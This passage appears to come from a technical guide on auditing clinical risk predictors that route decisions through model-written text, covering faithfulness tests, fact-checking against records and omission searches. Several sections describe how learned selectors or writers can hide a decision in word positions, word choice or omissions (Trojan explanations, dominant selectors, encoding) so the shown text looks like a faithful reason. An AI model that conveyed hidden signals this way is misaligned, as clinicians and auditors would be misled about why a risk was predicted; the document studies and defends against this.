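Critics argue that this guarantee can hold perfectly in a system whose text explains nothing. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct one for film reviews:

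1. An opaque classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. A selector keeps the first word of the review if the decision was positive, and the first two words if it was negative.
3. A second classifier receives only the kept words, and learns to count them.

The final prediction depends only on the extract, and the system is as accurate as the opaque classifier inside it, but the extract might be "The" or "The film".

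Nobody would accept that as an explanation, so Zheng and colleagues disguise it. The selector now keeps the three most positive words in the review if the hidden decision was positive, and the three most negative if it was negative. The extract looks sensible, but the hidden classifier still decides before the selector picks any words. Developers could also train a single network to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together. Its architecture would look like that of a faithful system, so an assessor who traced the routes from the equations would find nothing wrong.

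Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In a *Trojan explanation*, the extract carries information in a form the reader wouldn't think to look for, such as the position of the kept words or the number of commas. With a *dominant selector*, the predictor may respond to the words normally, but the selector had already reached an answer on other grounds and chose the words to produce it.

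In their example of a dominant selector, a reviewer finds a film about Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector learned to imitate extracts chosen by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but extracts "disappointed". If the film had been about Hawaii, the prediction would have been positive. The prediction depends only on the extract, even though the extract doesn't contain the word that changed the outcome.

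Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether this was possible in existing systems. They trained a separate network to predict each system's decision from only the positions of the kept words. On film reviews, where random guessing would score 50%, it scored 69% for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH. On news articles in four categories, where random guessing would score 25%, it scored 41% and 35%. The predictors therefore could have used information in the positions, though Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the results don't prove that they did.

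A learned writer is less constrained than any of these selectors because it selects the words as well as the facts, and either can convey a prediction. A text-only route can't rule out this problem, called encoding, because one bit is enough to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well people understand the selection. They replaced single words in sentences from film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. In one model, the kept words changed in about a third of these cases, and over 70% of the changes were away from the replaced word. In the other, less accurate model, they changed in 23%. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match extracts to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

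This evidence is a weaker argument against faithfulness than the counterexample, because an unstable selector can still pass on an extract that shows exactly what the predictor read, both before and after the change. But the instability undermines any account of why the selector chose these words. If the invented patient's summary had mentioned creatinine only because a nurse wrote "lives by himself" instead of "lives alone", a clinician would be wrong to read the mention as a judgement about the kidneys.

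### How far the defence can go

Because FRESH trains its models separately, the extraction rule never receives a reward for helping the second classifier. This arguably removes the main incentive for the two to develop a private code. The results partly support this argument. FRESH's kept positions revealed less about its decisions than the older method's did on film reviews and news, but more on clinical trial reports (39% against 33%). The importance scores come from a model trained on the answers, so the extract can accidentally reflect that model's verdict, and the second classifier can learn to use it. The argument doesn't apply to ReToP and RASPER, because both train the writer on the predictor's success.

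According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an extract can honestly be presented either as a summary made before any decision or as evidence for a decision already made. They argue that a select-then-predict system guarantees neither when both components have trained on the final task. A true summariser would have to know nothing about that task, and in 2020 they knew of no such system.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor reads the whole document and decides, a selector then finds an extract, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from the extract alone. The choice of extract can't have influenced the decision, because it came later. Zheng and colleagues object that the predictor has to judge fragments unlike the documents it normally reads, so its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by including randomly shortened texts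 in the predictor's training. The reversed order is a more serious problem for a hospital that wants the text to be part of the mechanism. The extract supports the decision, but other evidence in the document may have mattered more, and deleting the extract from the screen wouldn't change the decision.

Zheng and colleagues go further, saying that accepting an extract nobody can account for is not really different from accepting a bare prediction. That seems too strong. A doctor who knows that the creatinine of 1.9 was a laboratory error can correct the text and run the predictor again, which she couldn't do with only a prediction of 0.62. Their objection does hold for the step from record to text, where the doctor has no comparable check.

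The underlying disagreement is about what users will infer. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term *aligned faithfulness* for an explanation that describes the causal steps accurately and works the way people assume it does. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that this property belongs to interpretations, because evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. The predictor's input is evidence, and "The risk is high because the kidneys are failing" is an interpretation of it that needs its own support.

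### Limiting what the writer can pass on

Freezing the predictor makes a private code harder to develop, because only the writer can adapt. The main training experiment in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* used a frozen predictor. The writer read a simulated student's answers to 50 arithmetic questions and produced several candidate summaries. The predictor used each summary to predict the student's answers to 20 new questions, and training favoured the summaries that led to more correct predictions than the others. The method can also reward reconstructing past answers, but this experiment rewarded only correct predictions on the new questions.

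Those 20 questions probably matter as much as the frozen predictor. The writer didn't see them, so it couldn't list the answers, and a one-word verdict such as "weak" would have been little help in telling a question about division from one about negative numbers. It had to write a description of the student that was useful for many purposes. A system that predicts only readmission lacks this protection, because its predictor needs only a single verdict.

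Because the students were simulated, the researchers knew exactly what each one understood. For the 135 test students with at least three misconceptions, prediction accuracy rose from 74% to 82% during training. GPT-5, acting as a judge, also found that the summaries became more accurate about which operations the students had mastered. But there was no significant change in how often the summaries identified real misconceptions, which a teacher might care about most, or invented false ones.

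Predicting through the text bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly on average. On real answers from the education platform Eedi, with no task-specific training, predictions from a summary were between 7 percentage points less accurate and 4 points more accurate than predictions from the full history, depending on the language model. There is also some evidence that the predictor uses what the summaries state. In one test, the researchers removed all the questions about one operation from the student's history. Adding a sentence to the summary about the student's mastery of that operation then raised accuracy from 75% to 79%.

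In this design, a teacher can read and edit all the information the predictor has about the student. The teacher can't see how the writer inferred the student's state from 50 answers, or how the predictor gets from the summary to each answer. The paper claims that the training objective "ensures faithful summaries" because it penalises summaries that don't help prediction. It does penalise them, but the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues would also do well under this objective.

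Another option is not to train the writer on outcomes at all. McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, used an off-the-shelf language model, FLAN-T5, to search the notes of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. They asked the model whether each note contained evidence of a particular condition or risk factor and, if so, asked it to state that evidence briefly. They did not train the model on which statements would help the predictor, but their questions directed it to the three target diagnoses (cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema) and to risk factors that a clinician had listed. This is close to the uninformed summariser that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, though the text is no longer learned in the sense used here.

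### Making the predictor's arithmetic visible

McInerney and colleagues also opened up part of the predictor. A smaller language model, ClinicalBERT, converts each statement into a number for each diagnosis, which they call a vote. The system averages the votes, adds a baseline and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(b + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_E) / E)

Here v₁ to v_E are the votes of the E statements, b reflects how common the diagnosis is, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose b = −2, which corresponds to a risk of 0.12, and three statements have votes of 3, 1 and −1. Their average is 1, so the total is −1 and the risk is 0.27. Without the first statement, the average would be 0 and the risk would return to 0.12. The statements interact only through the average, so the clinician can trace the exact effect of each one.

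The display can still mislead. It shows, beside each statement, the risk that statement would produce alone. For the first statement, that is σ(−2 + 3), or 0.73, far above the patient's actual risk of 0.27. McInerney and colleagues noticed that these figures looked inflated and told their annotators to judge mainly the direction. The predictor also receives each statement's date and the question that prompted it, so a vote may partly reflect those.

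Four clinicians evaluated three versions of the system on 24 patients. They reviewed each patient's notes for about three minutes, estimated the risks, and then rated the statements that the system ranked highest. They found useful or very useful 38% of the generated statements ranked by votes, 24% of those ranked by the writer's confidence in its own text, and 26% of the sentences copied from the notes and ranked by votes. With only 53 to 56 statements in each group, these differences are suggestive at best.

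In seven cases the statements changed a clinician's estimate. Two of the changes raised the estimated risk of a condition that later appeared in the record, and five concerned other conditions. A clinician checked the 42 statements that didn't copy the notes directly and found that five were wholly or partly invented. Annotators had rated three of those five useful. The evaluation therefore measures whether the statements help and persuade clinicians, while the evidence that they contributed to the predicted risk comes from the formula. How FLAN-T5 comes to generate a statement and how ClinicalBERT turns a sentence into a vote of 3 remain hidden.

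*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) applies the same idea to larger pieces of text. Its system, CALM, divides a patient's notes into components, such as "Present Illness" and "Allergies", or the answers to 50 fixed questions. One language model reads and scores each component separately, and the average of the scores plus a constant determines the risk. A second version, CALM², adds scores for pairs of components, so a laboratory value can count for more in an older patient.

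The separation made predictions slightly worse. When predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 when it read all the sections together. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative when the outcome is rare, fell from 0.532 to 0.496. Training CALM to also match the unrestricted model's probabilities raised this area to 0.517. On a third dataset, of long discharge notes, CALM did about as well as the unrestricted models.

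These scores also exposed a fault in CALM, which gave different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" even though both mean that the patient is breathing without extra oxygen. The display shows precisely how much each phrase contributed, but a clinician would take the number to describe the patient's breathing, when it applies only to that exact string of characters.

Section scores can also mislead because different sets of scores can produce the same predictions. If the developers added 2 to every patient's "Allergies" score and subtracted 2 from every patient's "Present Illness" score, the average would stay the same and no prediction would change, but the sections' apparent importance would. K and colleagues report that "Present Illness" and "Allergies" were the most influential sections in the admission notes, measured by the average size of their scores. "Allergies" is a surprising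 result for a model that predicts death, and an assessor should ask whether the developers centred each section's scores on its average before ranking them. Comparisons within a section, like the one between the two room-air phrases, don't have this problem.

CALM is most informative when the components are small, such as "lives alone: yes". If a component is three paragraphs of medical history, the clinician has to guess which sentence affected its score. Pairs also add many more scores to review, because 50 answers would produce 1,225 pairs. The language model that scores each component is still as opaque as any other language model.

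*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* describes a way to remove the influence of wording. In its LangCBM system, a model that produces text from images describes the concepts it sees, and a lightweight procedure extracts them from the description before classification. If the classifier receives only the extracted values, it can't respond to a comma or a choice between synonyms. For the invented patient, the text would become four entries: ejection fraction 30, creatinine change +0.8, furosemide yes, lives alone yes.

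The paper reports competitive accuracy on images. It also reports high accuracy after someone corrects the concepts, which suggests the classifier uses them. A user can inspect the description and the extracted concepts, but not how the model arrived at the description. Even after extraction, the writer's choice of facts can reveal its verdict to the classifier. If the writer mentioned "lives alone" selectively, the entry would be blank for other patients, and the classifier could learn from the blank.

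### Three claims to certify

An assessor may be asked to sign any of three statements about the 0.62, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

A text-only route is built to support the claim "This is what the predictor read." To certify that claim, the assessor needs the exact text that entered the predictor, including any instructions, dates or headings the software added. Many language models have a length limit, and if the software cuts off the end of a long summary, the screen may show sentences the predictor never received. If the system averages over several rewrites, as ReToP can, the claim covers all of them. Running the predictor again on the saved input should return 0.62.

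The claim "these stated facts drove the risk" is about what would happen if the facts were different. A text-only route makes this much easier to test, because no other input can compensate for an edit to the text. Additive designs also give the contribution of each statement, but the room-air example shows why that isn't enough. The assessor has to vary the fact and its phrasing separately and find that the predicted risk changes only with the fact.

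The claim "This is how the record led to the risk" also covers the writer, so a system can pass every test of the second claim and still fail this one. Suppose the writer mentions rising creatinine only for patients with many earlier admissions, even though it rose just as much in others, and the predictor learns to weight the statement heavily. Changing the statement in the text lowers the invented patient's risk from 0.62 to 0.35, so the statement did affect the prediction. But if the earlier admissions were deleted from the record and the writer were run again, the statement would disappear and the risk would again fall. The clinician would attribute the risk to the patient's kidneys, although the earlier admissions determined whether the text mentioned creatinine.

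None of these four designs can support the third claim, because in each a language model produces or scores the text by a process that nobody can follow. A hospital could come closer to supporting it by replacing the learned writer with a fixed rule, such as printing every laboratory value outside the normal range. Every line would then follow from the rule, though the predictor would still need testing. This change would probably reduce accuracy, since ReToP predicted mortality much less well when its writer was untrained.

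## Checking the text against the patient's record

A hospital can check whether the writer's four statements are true by comparing them with the patient's record, even if it can't see why the writer chose them. Because this check doesn't use the predictor or the predicted risk of 0.62, it can't establish that the text accounts for that risk.

A prediction can depend on a false statement and be unaffected by a true one. But the statements have to be correct before anyone cites them to a clinician as the reasons a patient's risk is high.

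### One claim at a time

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of check. A language model splits both the text and the notes in the patient's record into atomic claims, short sentences that each assert one thing about the patient. The system stores the claims from the notes in a searchable database. For each claim in the text, it retrieves up to 50 relevant claims from the notes, and the model marks the claim in the text "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

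Their "Not Supported" label covers both contradictions and claims that the record only partly supports. It is more useful to keep contradictions separate, as the judging instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) do. A claim is then supported if the record states or entails it, contradicted if the record contains something incompatible with it, and unsupported if the record does neither. The invented patient's text might come out like this:

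| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has heart failure | A diagnosis code and a cardiologist's note | Supported |
| Ejection fraction is 30% | 30% two years ago, 45% last week | Contradicted |
| Creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL | A result from the day of admission | Supported |
| Creatinine rose to 1.9 mg/dL | A result from the fourth day | Supported |
| The patient went home on furosemide | A note that a doctor considered it; a discharge list without it | Contradicted |
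| The patient lives alone | Nothing about the home | Unsupported |

A quick search of the record would miss both contradictions because "30%" and "furosemide" both appear in it. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, some summaries made mistakes like the furosemide one, listing a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* treats certainty as part of the claim, so changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", or the reverse, counts as a contradiction.

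A summary can report a real event but give a false reason for it, so reasons need to be checked separately. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, a summary said a patient was put on a breathing tube because of septic shock, but the reason in the notes was a planned procedure. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary that attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control. The doctors had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Text shown beside a predicted risk is especially prone to this mistake, because a phrase like "worsening control" might make a bad outcome seem more likely.

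Splitting the text into claims can also introduce errors. One summary that Chung and colleagues processed listed several tests, then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't show. The assessor should therefore compare each doubtful claim with its original sentence before blaming the writer.

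Inferences are harder to label. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects that strict checking treats legitimate clinical reasoning as fabrication. In the study of physicians' calls, for example, a model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, from a patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis. The raters called the diagnosis a hallucination because the callers had mentioned only those two facts, though a doctor might well have drawn the same conclusion.

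A learned writer may deserve stricter checks because its training rewards statements that move the predicted risk in the right direction. An inferred diagnosis could therefore reflect the writer's forecast more than the medical evidence. An assessor can label inferences separately, list the facts behind each one, and ask a clinician whether those facts are enough.

It also matters which record the checker uses. RASPER's writer receives only discharge notes. If it produced "lives alone" and the only confirmation was in a document it never received, the claim would be true but the writer would have guessed it. The record can also be wrong, so a claim can be fully supported by it and still be false about the patient. Chung and colleagues treat everything in the record as true, but acknowledge that misdiagnoses and outdated, copied passages can persist for years.

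### Human and model judges

Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays in MIMIC-III. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label. The clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims from model-written summaries, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one of them had labelled "Not Supported".

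Part of that fall occurs because the second figure excludes every claim that all three clinicians considered supported. But if the figure averages over pairs of clinicians, as such figures usually do, a two-to-one split counts as 33%. An average of 34% would then mean that all three rarely marked the same claim "Not Supported". Some disagreements may have been only about whether to choose "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". Even so, one clinician's list of errors is a weak standard. Two clinicians should label the claims independently, a third should settle their disagreements, and the hospital should see how many there were.

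The model judge matched the clinicians' final labels on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician at this task, but they compared the model with a consensus and the clinicians with one another. A single clinician would probably agree with the consensus more often than with another clinician. The high proportion of true claims also inflates any judge's agreement rate. In one sample summary, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as supported. If that were typical, a judge that approved every claim would be right about 90% of the time.

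The share of faulty claims that a judge catches is more informative, and it can be very low. Kamalov used a rule-based program to compare the dementia narratives with the patients' data and with the estimated contribution of each test. In a review of 50 narratives, 27 gave the wrong direction for a contribution or misstated a fact about the patient, such as sex. The program flagged none of them. When two language models judged larger samples, the program had caught only 2% and 6% of the narratives in which they found direction errors.

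A model judge did much better, agreeing with the review on whether there was such an error in 22 of 24 narratives. But Claude Fable 5.1, one of the two models used as the judge, had drafted the review's labels, and a physician then confirmed all 50 sets without changes. The agreement may partly reflect tendencies the models share.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report that their system flagged 81% to 100% of the sentences that clinicians had identified as hallucinated, depending on the dataset and clinician. That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but at the low end the system missed nearly one in five. Simple similarity scores are not a substitute for this kind of check. When Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compared an expert's explanation about rib fractures with nonsense about a chat session, a standard measure of similarity in meaning scored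 the pair 0.88 out of 1.

### Looking for what is missing

Checking every claim in the text can't reveal a fact that the writer left out. Suppose the invented patient does live alone, but a nurse visits every day. "Lives alone" would be true but would mislead a clinician about the patient's care at home. To find such omissions, the assessor has to pick out important facts from the record and look for each one in the text.

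Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to identify the sentences in the notes that doctors' own summaries reflected. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks which of these the new summary covers, and the rest become candidate omissions.

In a test on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 2.84. All but one of the summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed. The clinicians might have been too willing to confirm candidates, since they read a model-written note on the context of each one and saw no decoys.

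The method can also miss things. The top 100 contained on average only 52% of the sentences labelled as worth including, and nobody read the full records to count every omission. GPT-5-mini supplied those labels and agreed moderately with two clinicians. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.41 to 0.45 between the model and each clinician, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians. A search like this can therefore find omissions but can't establish that a text is complete.

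What counts as an omission depends on the purpose of the text. A summary of a hospital stay should mention a penicillin allergy, but a text about readmission probably needn't. Clinicians can also disagree widely about what was omitted. On one dataset, Bedi and colleagues' system missed an average of 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. It would help if clinicians listed the facts they need for the decision before seeing the text, so that its fluent prose doesn't influence the list. For readmission, the list might include earlier admissions, kidney function and help at home. The writer's omissions can also signal its own forecast to the predictor, and checking the text against the record can't detect this.

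### How often summaries are wrong

Several evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 found more omissions than inventions. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected ten physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. The comments included 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. In one of the five, the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had described it as severe. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only about 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, so some of the omissions came from notes the model never received.

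In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) reviewed summaries of 100 emergency visits. Lin and colleagues report that 42% of the GPT-4 summaries contained hallucinations and 47% omissions, though Williams and colleagues judged that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Kahl and colleagues also cite Asgari and colleagues (2025), who found much lower rates in 450 notes, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries of MIMIC-III records to be accurate.

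Studies can report error rates this far apart for similar texts if some count wrong statements and others count summaries that contain an error. If 2% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a summary of 30 statements has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. An assessor should therefore check whether a reported error rate is a percentage of statements or of summaries.

None of these studies tested a writer trained to improve a risk prediction, so their rates are only a rough guide. In Kamalov's study, larger models were also more accurate when a model judge checked their statements about whether a finding raised or lowered the risk. When the narrators had to fill in a fixed template, 74% of these statements were right for a model with 3 billion parameters, 88% for one with 7 billion and 92% for one with 14 billion. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a large commercial model, got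 only 2 of 4,228 wrong across all the formats tested. ReToP's writers have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a hospital shouldn't assume they are as accurate as the best commercial models.

### What clinicians made of ReToP's rewrites

Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues had people check the output of a writer trained on a predictor's success. They took 15 records for which ReToP had predicted mortality correctly and collected three rewrites of each: one from an untuned model, one from ReToP's writer before its alignment with the predictor, and one from the writer after alignment. The reviewers didn't know which system had produced each rewrite. Three of them, including one expert, rated whether the record supported the rewrite. Only the expert rated whether the rewrite contained features likely to support a clinical decision.

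| Writer | Supported by the record (yes / partly / no) | Clinically useful features (yes / partly / no) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 60% / 40% / 0% | 80% / 20% / 0% |
| ReToP before alignment | 73% / 27% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| ReToP after alignment | 71% / 22% / 7% | 7% / 47% / 46% |

The paper's "faithfulness" rating tests grounding, meaning whether the record supports the text. Alignment barely changed this rating. The percentages are consistent with 45 ratings, three for each record. If that is the count, "yes" fell from 33 to 32 and "no" rose from 0 to 3. All three "no" ratings could come from a single rewrite that every reviewer rejected. These numbers give little reason to think that alignment made the text less true, but they don't rule it out.

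Usefulness changed much more. Before alignment, the expert found all 15 rewrites partly useful. Afterwards, the percentages correspond to one useful rewrite, seven partly useful and seven not useful. In the example that Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues print, the writer kept 40 of the record's 51 laboratory tests before alignment and 34 after it. The untuned model kept everything but added that the patient's alcohol abuse might affect his medication, which the record didn't mention. ReToP's writer seems more likely to remove facts than to invent them. Support ratings don't measure omissions, so a rewrite that kept one true line and dropped everything else would still be rated "yes".

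Another problem is that the review excluded wrong predictions, where invented statements that mislead the predictor should be more common. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues also don't report how many of the 15 patients died. Only 2% of patients in this dataset did, so a system could be right about most patients in the dataset by always predicting survival. With 15 selected records and one expert's view of usefulness, the review raises a concern about aligned rewrites but can't settle it.

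### Unexpected features: insight or artefact

Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues call the features that the expert didn't expect "serendipitous" and suggest they are valuable for prediction, which could be right. Doctors don't normally forecast death at a patient's next hospital visit from a long list of codes and results, so their expectations may be a poor guide. Several slightly abnormal values could together indicate a frailty that no single value would. Alignment also improved mortality prediction.

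The features could instead be artefacts of the dataset. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test mainly when they fear a patient is getting worse. Having had the test would then predict death there, whatever the result, but would stop doing so if the doctors changed their habits. With so few deaths in the data, some features will also look predictive by chance.

A higher score on MIMIC-IV can't fully distinguish between these explanations, because a habit of that hospital's doctors would improve predictions for its other patients too. Results from other hospitals are more informative. Mortality predictions barely improved on the eICU records, which suggests artefacts, but only weakly, because that task was easier and left less room for improvement. A hospital could go further by testing whether each feature the expert rejected still predicts death in its own recent patients,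 and asking several specialists about those that do.

### How many claims to check

Suppose an assessor checks *n* claims and finds none unsupported. If the true rate of unsupported claims is p, and the claims are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 15 checked claims is found to be unsupported, the true unsupported rate could still be as high as 18%. This upper bound is approximately 3/n for n claims, so it falls to about 1% for 300 claims. The same calculation applies to whole texts. Reviewers did not answer "no" on support for any of ReToP's 15 pre-alignment rewrites, but even with perfect reviewers and a random sample, the true rate of unsupported rewrites could have been as high as 18%.

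Claims about the same patient aren't independent. If the writer confuses two scans, it may get the ejection fraction, the date and the diagnosis wrong together. The standard correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per patient and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within patients. With 300 claims from 30 patients, m is 10. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 300 claims provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 3.6%. Taking one random claim from each of 300 patients avoids the problem. At the pace of Chung and colleagues' clinicians, two people could label those claims in about 12 hours each. The sample should include patients whose predicted risks turned out to be wrong.

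A checker that misses many unsupported claims can undo the benefit of a large sample. If it catches half of them, the 1% bound becomes about 2%. If it catches 6%, the better of the two figures for Kamalov's rule-based program, the bound becomes about 17%, hardly better than the bound from checking 15 claims perfectly. Before relying on a check that finds no unsupported claims, the assessor can test the checker by altering some facts in a separate set of texts and counting how many of these errors it catches.

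## Testing whether the predictor uses what the text states

A predictor can ignore most of the statements in a text even if they are all true. To find out which statements affect the prediction, an assessor edits one statement at a time, runs the predictor again and compares the new risk with the original. The assessor leaves the patient's record and any other inputs unchanged, so that the effect of the text isn't mixed with that of a side route. This differs from the swap test, which replaces the whole text with another patient's.

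### Deleting, isolating and changing a statement

Let s be one statement in the text z, and f the predictor. The *deletion effect* is the amount by which the risk falls when the assessor removes s:

f(z) − f(z without s)

A positive value means that s raised the predicted risk, and a value near zero suggests that the prediction didn't depend on it. Statements that ought to lower the risk, such as "follow-up visit booked for Friday", should have negative deletion effects.

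The *sufficiency gap* compares the full text with the statement on its own:

f(z) − f(s alone)

A gap near zero means that the predictor gives about the same risk for this one statement as for the whole text. This result is hard to interpret unless the assessor also runs the predictor on an empty text. If an empty text gave 0.60, almost any sentence would look sufficient for a risk of 0.62.

For the *counterfactual edit effect*, the assessor replaces s with s′, which says something different about the same fact:

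f(z with s changed to s′) − f(z)

The original risk is subtracted from the risk after the edit, so a negative value means the edit lowered the risk. This measure is usually the most informative of these. Deleting "lives alone" removes both the fact and any mention of the patient's home, and the predictor might respond to either change. Replacing it with "lives with his daughter" keeps the mention and changes only the fact.

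Before running the edit, the assessor should write down which way they expect the prediction to move. If the text said that creatinine had fallen instead of risen, a clinician would expect a lower risk of readmission. Someone who saw the predicted risk go up before writing down an expectation could easily explain that too, perhaps by supposing that only very sick patients get the treatment that lowers creatinine.

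The assessor should also decide in advance how large a change must be to count. Kamalov did this in the dementia study by setting how far restoring a test had to move the predicted probability for a narrative to be correct in calling that test important. A relative cut-off doesn't set a minimum change. For one comparison, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) labels the top-scoring quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful, so about a quarter would get that label even if the model had ignored all of them.

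The deletion effect and the sufficiency gap come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which built on earlier work and called them comprehensiveness and sufficiency. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words supporting each answer. In the experiments that used these measures, a method scored every word in a document for importance. DeYoung and colleagues then deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the falls in the model's confidence. They repeated this with randomly ranked words as a baseline. On film reviews, deleting the words chosen by LIME, which estimates importance from the model's responses to altered inputs, lowered confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random deletion.

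Their results on articles about clinical trials are a reason not to trust an explanation just because it is convincing. The words the model attended to most matched the human marks far better than random words did (0.506 versus 0.014 out of 1). But deleting those words changed the model's confidence by only −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random words. The model was also poor at the task, with an F1 score of 0.429, so it may not have depended strongly on any small set of words.

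DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these measures to systems like the one by Lei and colleagues, which they regarded as faithful by construction. A text-only route would be exempt for the same reason, but the measures can still show which of the four statements the predictor used.

van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, ran a deletion test on clinical text. Their system, ProtoPatient, predicts diagnoses from hospital admission notes in MIMIC-III and highlights the words it relied on. They masked the highlighted words step by step for three diagnoses (sepsis, bleeding in the brain and pneumonia) and measured how quickly performance fell. It fell faster than when they masked words chosen by four post-hoc methods. However, they applied the post-hoc methods to a different model, PubMedBERT, so part of the difference could be that ProtoPatient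 copes less well with masked text. Two doctors also judged the highlights hardly relevant for 28 of 203 diagnoses, and the highlights in such cases often included punctuation and words like "the". If the predictor really did use the punctuation, those highlights would be faithful, and the doctors would be right to distrust the prediction.

### The invented patient, sentence by sentence

Suppose that the predictor receives only the text, and that the assessor gets these results for the invented patient:

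| What the predictor receives | Risk | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 0.62 | |
| The text without the creatinine sentence | 0.60 | Deletion effect: 0.02 |
| The text with "Creatinine fell from 1.9 to 1.1 mg/dL" | 0.61 | Edit effect: −0.01 |
| The text without "Lives alone" | 0.41 | Deletion effect: 0.21 |
| The text with "Lives with his daughter" | 0.43 | Edit effect: −0.19 |
| Only the creatinine sentence | 0.33 | Sufficiency gap: 0.29 |
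| Only "Lives alone" | 0.56 | Sufficiency gap: 0.06 |
| An empty text | 0.31 | |

Reversing the creatinine result moves the risk in the expected direction, but by only 0.01. The creatinine sentence on its own gives a risk of 0.33, barely above the 0.31 for an empty text. "Lives alone" has a larger effect on every measure. Deleting it lowers the risk by a third, and on its own it raises the risk most of the way from 0.31 to 0.62.

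A clinician who saw the text beside the 0.62 would probably attribute the risk to the heart and kidneys. She might order another creatinine test and, if the result was back to 1.1, take the patient off the list for a follow-up visit because the reason for the high risk seemed to have gone. But running the predictor again on the updated text would have given a risk of about 0.61. She would also probably skim past "lives alone", the last and shortest statement. Without it, the risk would be below 0.5, the threshold at which her hospital arranges a visit. Yet if she learned that the patient's daughter had moved in, she would have no reason to think the prediction was out of date.

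These numbers describe only the predictor. The patient's kidneys may strongly affect whether he returns to hospital, even though this predictor gives them almost no weight. The numbers also don't show that company at home would keep him well, because people who live alone may differ from others in ways that the predictor has learned to associate with the phrase.

One patient's results also explain only one prediction. To test whether the predictor generally uses creatinine, the assessor can make the same edit for many patients and count how often the risk moves in the expected direction. If each risk were equally likely to rise or fall, 60 or more out of 100 would move in that direction about 3% of the time. The assessor should also report the sizes of the changes, because the count would be perfect even if the edit lowered every risk by only 0.001.

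### When two sentences carry the same fact

A deletion effect near zero can also mean that the predictor found the same information elsewhere in the text. Suppose that the writer had produced a longer text for the invented patient, with both the creatinine sentence and "Acute kidney injury during the stay", and that this text gave a risk of 0.70. The assessor deletes each sentence, and then both:

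| Kidney sentences left in the text | Risk |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 |
| Only "Acute kidney injury during the stay" | 0.69 |
| Only the creatinine sentence | 0.68 |
| Neither | 0.48 |

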